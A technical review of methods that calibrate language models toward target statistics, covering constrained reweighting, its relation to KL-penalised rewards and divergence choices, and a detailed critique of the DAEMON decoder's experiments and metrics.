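The remaining gap between the student's average and its target determines the coefficient, so it can't vanish unless the constraint needs no correction. In the looping example, the best student loops 16.2% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 10.9% with λ = 0.01. A smaller λ brings the averages closer to the targets, but it also weakens the divergence term, which helps keep an imperfect student near the base model. Smith and colleagues choose λ by trying a range of values.

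CGM-reward does use the fitted coefficients. It minimises D(π||q), which we can expand by inserting the formula for q:

D(π||q) = D(π||p) + (average of μ·f(x) under π) + log Z

The last term is constant, so training does not require computing Z. Training lowers the student's average energy while penalizing divergence from the base model. The distributional policy gradient has the same target distribution but minimizes the divergence with its arguments reversed, D(q||π).

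Fitting coefficients from samples becomes infeasible with too many constraints, and CGM-reward has the same limit because it uses those coefficients. In simulations, Smith and colleagues found that CGM-relax still removed most of the violation with 1,000 constraints, though it moved further from the base model than necessary. It did better than CGM-reward even when they gave CGM-reward the exact coefficients. Both methods were less effective on rare features. When the target was to halve an outcome's probability, both removed 80–90% of the error for outcomes that started at 1%, but only about half for those that started at 0.1%. Batches contained 100 samples, so at 0.1% most of them had no example of the outcome.

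Smith and colleagues' language-model experiment used Gemma-2-9B-IT, Google's nine-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, to write children's stories that began "Once upon a time there was a" followed by a profession. Only 18% of its stories about lawyers had a female lawyer, whereas 41% of American lawyers were women in 2024. Prompting the model to choose men and women with roughly equal probability reduced the imbalance but left it substantial, so they kept that request in the prompt and trained the model as well.

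A simple program scored each story from −1 (male) to 1 (female), using pronouns, titles and first names. The target was an average of 0 for each of eight professions separately. Training adjusted 110 million added parameters, with 64 stories per profession in each batch. Smith and colleagues then generated 2,048 stories per profession and measured the imbalance as

|male − female| / (male + female)

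averaged over the professions. They repeated the training five times for each method.

Khalifa and colleagues' method cut the imbalance by about 81%. CGM-reward did slightly better at the same distance from the base model, and CGM-relax cut the imbalance by up to 94% but moved further from the base model. For a profession that starts at 18% women, an 81% cut would raise the share to about 44%, and a 94% cut to about 48%. Even the student furthest from the base model differed from it by less than 0.01 nats per token. Smith and colleagues saw no decline in story quality.

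Among six professions left out of training, the imbalance fell significantly for four but grew for the other two. A student can therefore apply a correction to new prompts, but a developer who relies on this needs to check the correction on the prompts that matter.

Calibration can also damage outputs in ways that the constrained averages don't measure. Smith and colleagues trained an image model with CGM-relax to produce six kinds of wild animal equally often. The total variation distance from equal shares fell from 0.306 to 0.101, but after training about 8% of the images fitted none of the six kinds, and some blended several animals.

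### The link to KL-penalised rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat models, has nearly the same mathematical form. It typically fits a reward R(x) to people's judgements of texts and then trains the model to maximise

(average of R(x) under π) − β D(π||p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model. Write p_R(x) = p(x) exp(R(x)/β)/Z. Taking the logarithm of p_R and averaging over the student's texts gives

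D(π||p_R) = log Z − (1/β) × [(average of R(x) under π) − β D(π||p)]

Maximising the objective is therefore the same as minimising D(π||p_R), as Korbak and colleagues prove. If π can be any distribution, the optimum is p_R, an exponential reweighting of the base model. It equals the information projection when R(x)/β = −μ·f(x), up to an additive constant. CGM-reward uses R(x) = −μ·f(x) and β = 1.

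This qualifies the earlier argument that reward maximisation can't impose a constraint on an average. With a KL penalty it can, if the ratio of reward to β is right, but the objective doesn't specify that ratio. The developer chooses the reward and β, which determine the averages, whereas the projection computes the coefficients from averages the developer has chosen.

Suppose a developer gives looping texts a reward of −1 and all others 0. In the looping example, the optimal model's looping share depends on β as follows:

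| β | Weight of a looping text | Looping share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.37 | 19.7% |
| 0.56 | 0.17 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.003% |

A β of 0.56 matches the human share of 10%, and a smaller β pushes the model's share below that. With β below about 0.2, the trained model predicts human text worse than the base model does. The right β also depends on the base model. If a newer model looped only 15% of the time, the same reward with β = 0.56 would reduce its looping to 2.9%, while refitting the coefficient to the target would give 10% again. With DAEMON's metrics, a fixed reward for diversity would push a model that already matches the human average of 92.5 above it.

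The equivalence concerns the optimum, which training may not reach. Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with a KL-penalised reward on 17 requirements for single texts, such as containing a given word. The penalised reward did slightly better at meeting the requirements, but its training was less stable and its texts were less varied. When the requirement was very positive text, two sentences made up 7,978 of the 10,000 samples from the model trained with the penalised reward. The reward in these tests was 1 or 0, so the optimum would preserve the relative probabilities of all the texts that pass. At that optimum, two sentences could make up 80% of the output only if they already made up most of the base model's very positive texts, so the collapse almost certainly came from training, not the objective.

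### When the student can't match the target

If the student can reproduce q exactly, D(q||π) and D(π||q) are both zero when it does, so the choice between them affects only how training proceeds. Otherwise, minimizing one gives a different student from minimizing the other.

Suppose half of the target's texts are "AA" and half are "BB", but the student has to choose its two tokens independently. The student that minimises D(q||π) picks A or B with equal probability each time, so it covers both texts, but half of its output is "AB" or "BA", which the target never produces. Any chance of producing "AB" or "BA" would make D(π||q) infinite, so the student that minimises this divergence always writes "AA" or always writes "BB". The first behaviour is called mean-seeking and the second mode-seeking. This distinction didn't apply to the projection itself, but it matters for a student.

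*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without reinforcement learning. DPO starts from the formula for the optimal reweighted model, but the paper shows that in practice it gives a mean-seeking approximation. The proposed alternative, exact optimisation, also avoids reinforcement learning. With enough samples, it moves the student in the same direction as reinforcement learning would, whatever the student's form, and so reaches the mode-seeking solution.

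Mode-seeking makes sense for an assistant that needs one good answer. It is riskier when the aim is to match human text, because a student that never writes "BB" has an infinite loss on half of what people write. Neither direction guarantees that the student will match the target averages. In the example, the mean-seeking student begins the right share of its texts with A but repeats a token in only half of its texts instead of all. The mode-seeking student correctly repeats a token in every text but begins either all or none of its texts with A.

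Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, generalise the distributional policy gradient to the whole family of f-divergences. The program samples from the student and changes the log-probability of each text according to a score that depends only on π(x)/q(x). The table shows these scores, with a constant subtracted so that a text with the right probability scores zero:

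| Divergence | Text ten times too rare | Text ten times too common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D(q||π) | +9.0 | −0.9 |
| D(π||q) | +2.3 | −2.3 |
| Jensen-Shannon | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| Total variation | +0.5 | −0.5 |

D(q||π) heavily penalises giving too little probability to texts that are likely under q, which encourages coverage but lets a few rare texts dominate an update. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, penalises this more moderately. On thirteen tasks, Go and colleagues found that no divergence was always best, though Jensen-Shannon often gave a good balance between meeting the preferences and keeping variety. Training with Jensen-Shannon often gave a lower D(q||π) than training with D(q||π) itself. This must reflect how well each objective works in training, because no student could have a lower D(q||π) than one that minimised it perfectly.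 The differences persisted as they enlarged the student from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

In the Gemma experiment, CGM-reward and the method of Khalifa and colleagues used the same coefficients and batch size but opposite directions, and their results were nearly the same. This suggests that the direction matters less when the student is capable and the correction is simple.

### What an autoregressive student loses

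Ji and colleagues decided against training a student model for DAEMON. They argue that training one "compromises the modeling capacity" of the energy-based model, and cite theoretical work showing that energy-based models can express more distributions than autoregressive ones.

Any distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, so in principle an autoregressive model can represent the reweighted distribution. In practice, a network of fixed size has to compute those probabilities. An energy-based model can check a property once the text is complete, while the student has to anticipate it from the first token. Khalifa and colleagues mention an extreme case, a rule that uses a hash function to reject about half of all sentences, which is trivial to check on a finished sentence but practically impossible to anticipate. Repetition is much easier to anticipate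 because the student's input includes the text it has already generated.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested for this limit. They sampled a million texts from GPT-2 small, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". These are exact samples from the target distribution, so the student could learn from them by ordinary supervised training. At the lowest loss on held-out texts, only 56% of the student's output contained the word, and higher shares came with overfitting. They suggest that such constraints may be hard to impose strictly without moving far from the original model. But with only about 4,100 training texts, the result could equally reflect a lack of data.

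The objection also applies to DAEMON's own sampler, since resampling from 25 candidates doesn't reproduce the energy-based model either. With the correct weight of 12.5 for texts about women, 43% of the resampled biographies would be about women instead of 50%. This is closer than the student's 36.7%, but it requires generating 25 texts per answer.

A student's errors are also easier to measure. A developer can generate thousands of texts with little compute and compare their averages with the targets. The student's probabilities add up to one by construction, so its loss on human text can be computed exactly, without estimating Z. The projection's guarantee of a lower loss doesn't extend to the student, but a developer can check whether the loss fell.

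In the earlier example where half of the prefixes are prone to loops, the normalising constant is 1/4 for those prefixes and 1 for the rest. A program that uses P(x)/r(x) without dividing by each prefix's own constant gives the loop-prone prefixes only a quarter of the weight they should have in training. A perfect student would still learn the right distribution, but a limited one would learn too little from the prefixes that most need correcting. CGM-reward avoids this because the constant enters its loss only as an added term that doesn't depend on the student.

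A program can also combine training and sampling by using the trained student as the proposal. Reaching 50% women by rejection sampling would take 6.8 draws per accepted text from the original biography model, but only 1.4 from the student, because the program could accept every biography of a woman and 58% of the others. That would correct only the share of women. To correct the student's other errors as well, the program would have to weight each text by P(x)/π(x), which it can compute because both models supply exact probabilities.

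## Experiments on matching human text

Ji and colleagues tested DAEMON by resampling from 25 candidates, without training a student. They compared it with six other decoders and counted a score as good when it was close to the human average.

### The main experiment

The experiments used two base models, GPT-2 XL (2019) and OPT-6.7B (Meta, 2022), and texts from Wikipedia and the news site Wikinews. For each source, 512 human texts supplied the targets. The test sets had 802 Wikipedia texts and 1,488 news texts. The models continued prefixes of about 32 tokens, to a total of at most 256 tokens. (The paper describes them as 32-word prefixes but gives an average length of 24.8, which fits a limit of 32 tokens.) DAEMON used all nine metrics as constraints, while the competing methods used the settings their inventors recommended.

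These are the main scores for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia:

| Text | SEQ-REP-4 | TOK-REP-32 | Coherence | Diversity | Information content | MAUVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 0.48 | 21.3 | 62.3 | 92.5 | 23.2 | – |
| Greedy decoding | 60.9 | 65.5 | 60.2 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 59.7 |
| Nucleus sampling | 1.19 | 20.0 | 57.3 | 92.4 | 17.3 | 78.3 |
| Typical sampling | 0.81 | 17.4 | 54.9 | 94.5 | 30.1 | 78.7 |
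| Contrastive decoding | 1.31 | 28.2 | 68.7 | 85.9 | 7.6 | 77.8 |
| Contrastive search | 1.78 | 23.0 | 56.9 | 90.6 | 5.3 | 83.3 |
| DAEMON | 0.42 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 92.2 | 22.8 | 88.1 |

Every method except DAEMON scores far from human text on at least one metric. In their conference slides, Ji and colleagues average the distance from the human scores over the metrics and get 0.3 for DAEMON, 2.3 for nucleus sampling and 5.8 for contrastive decoding. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) warns that a single number oversimplifies text quality, and this average hides the fact that nucleus sampling is closer to human text than DAEMON on four of the nine metrics in the full list (SEQ-REP-2, TOK-REP-8, TOK-REP-16 and diversity). About three quarters of nucleus sampling's total distance comes from coherence and information content, which are both too low.

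The pattern holds for the other three combinations of model and source, with some exceptions. For example, with OPT-6.7B on news, top-k sampling's coherence of 65.7 is closer to the human 66.6 than DAEMON's 64.8 is.

DAEMON was the only method fitted to these averages, which largely explains its lead on the nine metrics. The scores show that the fit also holds on new texts and that 25 candidates are enough for a close match. Ji and colleagues also varied the rivals' settings and plotted coherence against diversity. DAEMON was more coherent than every rival at each level of diversity they considered, but it was again the only method with both metrics as constraints. The reported fall in perplexity adds little evidence, because the formula behind it is doubtful. MAUVE was the only one of the ten automatic scores that was not a constraint.

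### How much MAUVE can show

DAEMON has the highest MAUVE score in all four combinations. It beats the next-best method by 4.8 and 7.4 points on Wikipedia, but by only 1.1 and 1.5 points on news.

Two studies give some reason to trust MAUVE as a measure of text quality. Pillutla and colleagues found that its ranking of model sizes matched that of human raters, even under pure sampling, where the raters preferred a small model to a medium one. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) likewise reports that MAUVE correlates quite well with human judgements of quality, though it is insensitive to several surface-level changes.

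But MAUVE scores depend heavily on where the evaluator cuts the texts. Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, cut them at 128 tokens and got 91.5 for contrastive decoding and 78.0 for contrastive search on Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues cut them at 256 tokens and got the opposite order, with 77.8 for contrastive decoding and 83.3 for contrastive search. Both papers took the contrastive decoding texts from the public release by Li and colleagues. Ji and colleagues attribute the reversal to contrastive decoding, whose texts grow more repetitive as they get longer.

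*Adaptive Contrastive Search* (2024) reports scores for contrastive search on Wikipedia at five lengths between 64 and 192 tokens. The scores range from 69.7 to 82.8, partly because fewer texts reach the longer lengths. A 4.8-point lead at a single length, without error bars, is therefore modest evidence. The evidence is somewhat stronger because DAEMON leads in all four combinations.

MAUVE can also miss obvious errors. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, replaced ten consecutive tokens in each human text with random ones. With features from GPT-2 Large, MAUVE fell by 1.3% when the random tokens were at the start, 6.5% in the middle, and 99.4% at the end. With features from RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions, it fell by about 90% or more wherever they were. Ji and colleagues used GPT-2 XL features, which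 probably have the same weakness, because MAUVE takes its features from the last token and GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby text.

### The human comparison

For the human evaluation, Ji and colleagues picked 100 Wikipedia prefixes and continued them using GPT-2 XL with DAEMON and four rivals. Three annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared DAEMON's text with each rival's and chose a winner or a tie on each of three criteria. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses for DAEMON:

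| DAEMON against | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive decoding | 54–35 | 48–36 | 48–27 |
| Contrastive search | 53–34 | 47–29 | 41–33 |
| Nucleus sampling | 54–33 | 66–15 | 45–30 |
| Typical sampling | 53–30 | 62–19 | 44–23 |

DAEMON won more often than it lost in all twelve comparisons, and the paper marks ten of them as significant at p < 0.005. It doesn't name the test, but the marks agree with a sign test on 300 independent judgements except for two results in the first row. Under that test, the coherence result is marked although its p-value would be about 0.02, and the fluency result is unmarked although its p-value would be about 0.0005, so the coherence mark probably belongs in the fluency column.

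Three judgements of the same pair of texts aren't independent. If the annotators always agreed, there would be only 100 independent judgements per comparison, and only the coherence wins over nucleus and typical sampling would still have p-values below 0.005. The effective number is between 100 and 300, but the paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed. In a similar rating task, two raters' scores for the same texts had a rank correlation of 0.53 (Garcés Arias, 2026, *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation*).

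The human scores are also not fully independent of the constraints. Ji and colleagues rejected judgements they considered obviously wrong and had them redone. Their examples include a higher fluency rating for the more repetitive text and a higher coherence rating for the text with more jumbled topics. Such rules catch careless workers, but they also favour a method that constrains repetition and topical similarity. The paper doesn't report how many judgements were rejected or whether the people checking them knew which method had produced each text.

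The annotators judged which text was better, and the better text isn't necessarily closer to human averages. DAEMON's smallest winning margin on coherence was over contrastive decoding, which is further from the human averages than any other baseline except greedy decoding. Li and colleagues' raters preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling on Wikipedia by 71% to 20%, although nucleus sampling is much closer to those averages.

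Su and Xu asked four graders which of two texts was more likely to have been written by a human. On Wikipedia, the graders chose contrastive search over contrastive decoding by 65% to 33%. Contrastive search has the lower average information content of the two, at less than a quarter of the human value, so people evidently don't judge whether a text is human by that average.

Ji and colleagues' evaluation included no human-written continuations. It therefore supports the claim that people prefer DAEMON's text to that of four other methods using the same older model, but it does not show how far DAEMON's text still is from human writing.

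### Summarisation

Ji and colleagues also ran a smaller test with PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. DAEMON's summaries had the same average coherence as the human ones, 80.1. Their information content was 29.7, compared with 31.2 for the human summaries and 104.3 for nucleus sampling.

The ROUGE scores are more useful evidence because they measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with the human summary of the same article. DAEMON can't use them as constraints, since it generates text without the human summary.

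| Method | ROUGE-1 (words) | ROUGE-2 (word pairs) | ROUGE-L (longest common sequence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nucleus sampling | 34.4 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Top-k sampling | 38.7 | 15.0 | 35.6 |
| Contrastive search | 40.9 | 16.9 | 37.8 |
| DAEMON | 41.9 | 18.4 | 38.9 |

DAEMON's lead over contrastive search is small but consistent. The comparison leaves out beam search, a standard decoder for summarisation. DAEMON also chooses among several candidates, while each sampler returns its first draw, so some of the improvement over the samplers could come from having a choice at all.

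### What the ablation reveals

To find out what each constraint contributes, Ji and colleagues removed one group at a time and left all other settings alone. They used GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia. An asterisk marks a metric that had no constraint in that run:

| Constraints removed | SEQ-REP-4 | TOK-REP-32 | Coherence | Diversity | Information content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.42 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 92.2 | 22.8 |
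| Sequence repetition | 3.57* | 22.6 | 63.0 | 86.8 | 22.1 |
| Token repetition | 0.19 | 20.2* | 62.0 | 93.9 | 25.1 |
| Coherence | 0.37 | 22.3 | 57.6* | 92.6 | 23.8 |
| Diversity | 0.30 | 22.1 | 62.4 | 93.0* | 23.3 |
| Information content | 0.55 | 23.0 | 63.1 | 91.5 | 19.9* |
| (Human text) | 0.48 | 21.3 | 62.3 | 92.5 | 23.2 |

Most of the asterisked scores move away from the human value, as expected. Diversity is an exception because the sequence-repetition constraints almost determine it.

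If the projection were exact, removing some constraints wouldn't change the scores without asterisks, because those metrics are still constrained to the same averages. But without the sequence-repetition constraints, diversity fell to 86.8, although its target was still about 92.5. Without the token-repetition constraints, SEQ-REP-4 fell to 0.19, less than half the human average, and information content rose to 25.1.

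Ji and colleagues attribute such changes to correlations between the metrics. Correlation explains why an unconstrained metric moves when another constraint is removed, but not why a metric that is still constrained misses its target. That miss must come from a problem in the fitting or the sampling.

Chance variation in the test set is too small to explain the drop in diversity. Even if the diversity of individual texts had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 802 texts would have a standard error of 0.7. An incomplete fit is possible, but an error this large in diversity alone would give an overall relative error of about 0.025, 25 times the stated stopping threshold.

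The remaining possible causes are the known differences between fitting and generation: the sampler uses a lower temperature, weights each prefix separately and is limited to 25 candidates. Lowering the temperature generally makes repetition more common, so it may well have contributed. The coefficients also depend on only 512 machine texts, and perhaps few of those are very repetitive. The weighted averages from the fit would show how much of the error arose during fitting, but the paper doesn't give them.

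The same procedure comes much closer to its targets with all nine constraints. One possible reason is that Ji and colleagues chose the temperature and the number of candidates for that version. If so, those two settings contributed to the close match in the main experiment along with the coefficients, and each reduced version might have come closer to its targets with its own settings.

All nine constraints apparently stayed in place in the robustness test that varied the number of candidates and the temperature, although Ji and colleagues describe it as optimising a single metric. Coherence, for instance, was between 61.6 and 63.3 in every run, whereas it fell to 57.6 in the ablation when it had no constraint. The test therefore doesn't show what happens to the other eight metrics when DAEMON constrains only one.

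### Right averages, wrong text

None of the nine metrics measures truth or logical consistency. In one of the paper's randomly selected samples, DAEMON continues an encyclopedia entry on Chad. The text correctly places the country in the Sahel but describes a "temperate rainless climate and abundant rainfall". It also gives the population as around 8 million and the number of people employed in industry and agriculture as over 50 million. In another sample, a footballer signs for White Hart Lane, which was a stadium rather than a club.

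The rivals' samples are no more reliable. Typical sampling puts Chad under the Holy Roman Empire, and contrastive decoding has Chad bordering itself. These errors come from GPT-2 XL, and reweighting by the nine metrics has no direct way to remove them. A sentence about a dry climate and one about a rainless climate with abundant rainfall can have similar embeddings, similar repetition and similar surprisal. (For a prefix about the palm genus *Attalea*, the paper prints the same long continuation under both contrastive decoding and DAEMON. This is almost certainly a copying error, so one of the two samples is missing.)

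Nonsense can have an ordinary score on a single metric. He and colleagues built texts by joining random picks from the 100 most frequent 4-grams on Wikipedia. Their perplexity under GPT-2 Large was 18.2, lower than the 25.6 of human text. A somewhat larger set of 4-grams would presumably raise it to the human value. The share of repeated 4-grams would still distinguish the texts, since it was 12% in the nonsense and 2% in human text.

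Coherence has a different weakness, since a continuation that copies the prefix word for word would score 100. Ji and colleagues noticed that contrastive decoding tends to repeat earlier tokens, and suspect that this raises its score under SimCSE, the embedding model. That would help explain why contrastive decoding scores 68.7 on coherence while human text scores only 62.3.

DAEMON's target for coherence is the human average rather than the maximum, which limits the incentive to copy from the prefix. But coherence is only 57.6 without the constraint, so to raise it to 62.3 the weights have to favour candidates that resemble the prefix more closely. Some of these candidates develop the subject and others reuse the prefix's words, and the coherence score doesn't separate the two. The paper doesn't report how many phrases the continuations share with their prefixes. Comparing that number with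 the one for human text would show whether DAEMON reaches 62.3 partly by copying.

A text's measured information content depends on the model that scores it. He et al. found that GPT-2 models assign relatively low perplexity to text generated by other GPT-2 models. GPT-2 Small gave text from a fine-tuned copy of itself a perplexity of 21.1, while the larger OPT-2.7B gave the same text 24.2. If GPT-2 XL both generates and scores the text, a match with the human average may therefore disappear under another scoring model. Rescoring the human and generated texts with an unrelated model would test this and take little compute.

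Garcés Arias studied how such measurements relate to perceived quality, using 250 continuations by Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model. The analysis tracked how diversity changed through each text and compared the pattern with that of human texts. Similarity to the human pattern correlated with the quality ratings at 0.54. The correlation was only 0.15 for average log-probability under OPT-2.7B, which is closer to DAEMON's information content than to its coherence. Garcés Arias notes that the higher figure may partly reflect differences between decoding methods. Some texts came from beam search, which is prone to loops, and a few very repetitive texts could produce much of that correlation.

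### Newer models

GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B are now old models, and recent decoding research has not tested DAEMON on their successors. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B to compare its own method with eleven others on Wikipedia text. It did not include DAEMON, as it concentrated on samplers and light adjustments to next-token probabilities. It found that standard decoders still chose one of the model's top two tokens much more often than human writers did.

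The data for a new test already exist. *GUARD* (2025) used the same two sources and several of the same metrics with six newer models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3. Smith and colleagues came closest to testing the projection on a newer model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, but they trained a student model and constrained the gender of story characters rather than the properties of human prose.

Results from old models may not carry over to newer ones, which can repeat themselves less than people do, rather than more. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared 120 texts by language models with 240 by people. On a measure of repetition at close range, the models averaged 6.9 and the people 16.4. A repetition penalty would widen this gap, but DAEMON could in principle narrow it, because its coefficients can raise an average as well as lower it.

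The correction might be too large to make in practice. The highest score among the 120 machine texts was 10.8, so no reweighting of that sample could reach the human average of 16.4, which is 4.8 machine-text standard deviations above the machine average. If the machine scores followed a bell curve, the projection would be about 11.6 nats from the base model, and resampling would need on the order of 100,000 candidates. This is only a rough indication, since the measure isn't one of DAEMON's and the machine texts were much longer.

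### Missing comparisons

The main results don't include the most basic control, which is plain sampling from the base model at DAEMON's own temperature (0.97 on Wikipedia). Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the weights and how much from the slightly lower temperature.

A fair comparison would also give the other methods 25 candidates. Nucleus sampling, for example, could draw 25 texts and return the most coherent one, or the one whose scores are closest to the human averages. If people liked those texts as much as DAEMON's, the benefit would come from choosing among candidates, and the projection would be unnecessary for quality.

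Ji and colleagues also did not try other samplers with the same energy. Running the Metropolis-Hastings rule over the same 25 candidates would require almost no extra computation. If this moved the averages away from those of human text, it would suggest that the coefficients or the temperature had been compensating for an incomplete correction.

The most informative addition would be metrics that play no part in the fit. The ablation partly fills this gap, because each asterisked score is for a metric that DAEMON wasn't constraining. Without its constraint, SEQ-REP-4 was 3.57, further from the human 0.48 than top-k sampling (2.11) or nucleus sampling (1.19). Coherence without its constraint was 57.6, about the same as for nucleus sampling. Information content without its constraint was 19.9, somewhat closer to the human value than nucleus sampling's 17.3. Matching the other metrics therefore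 did little to bring the omitted one closer to its human value, unless it was nearly redundant, as diversity is.
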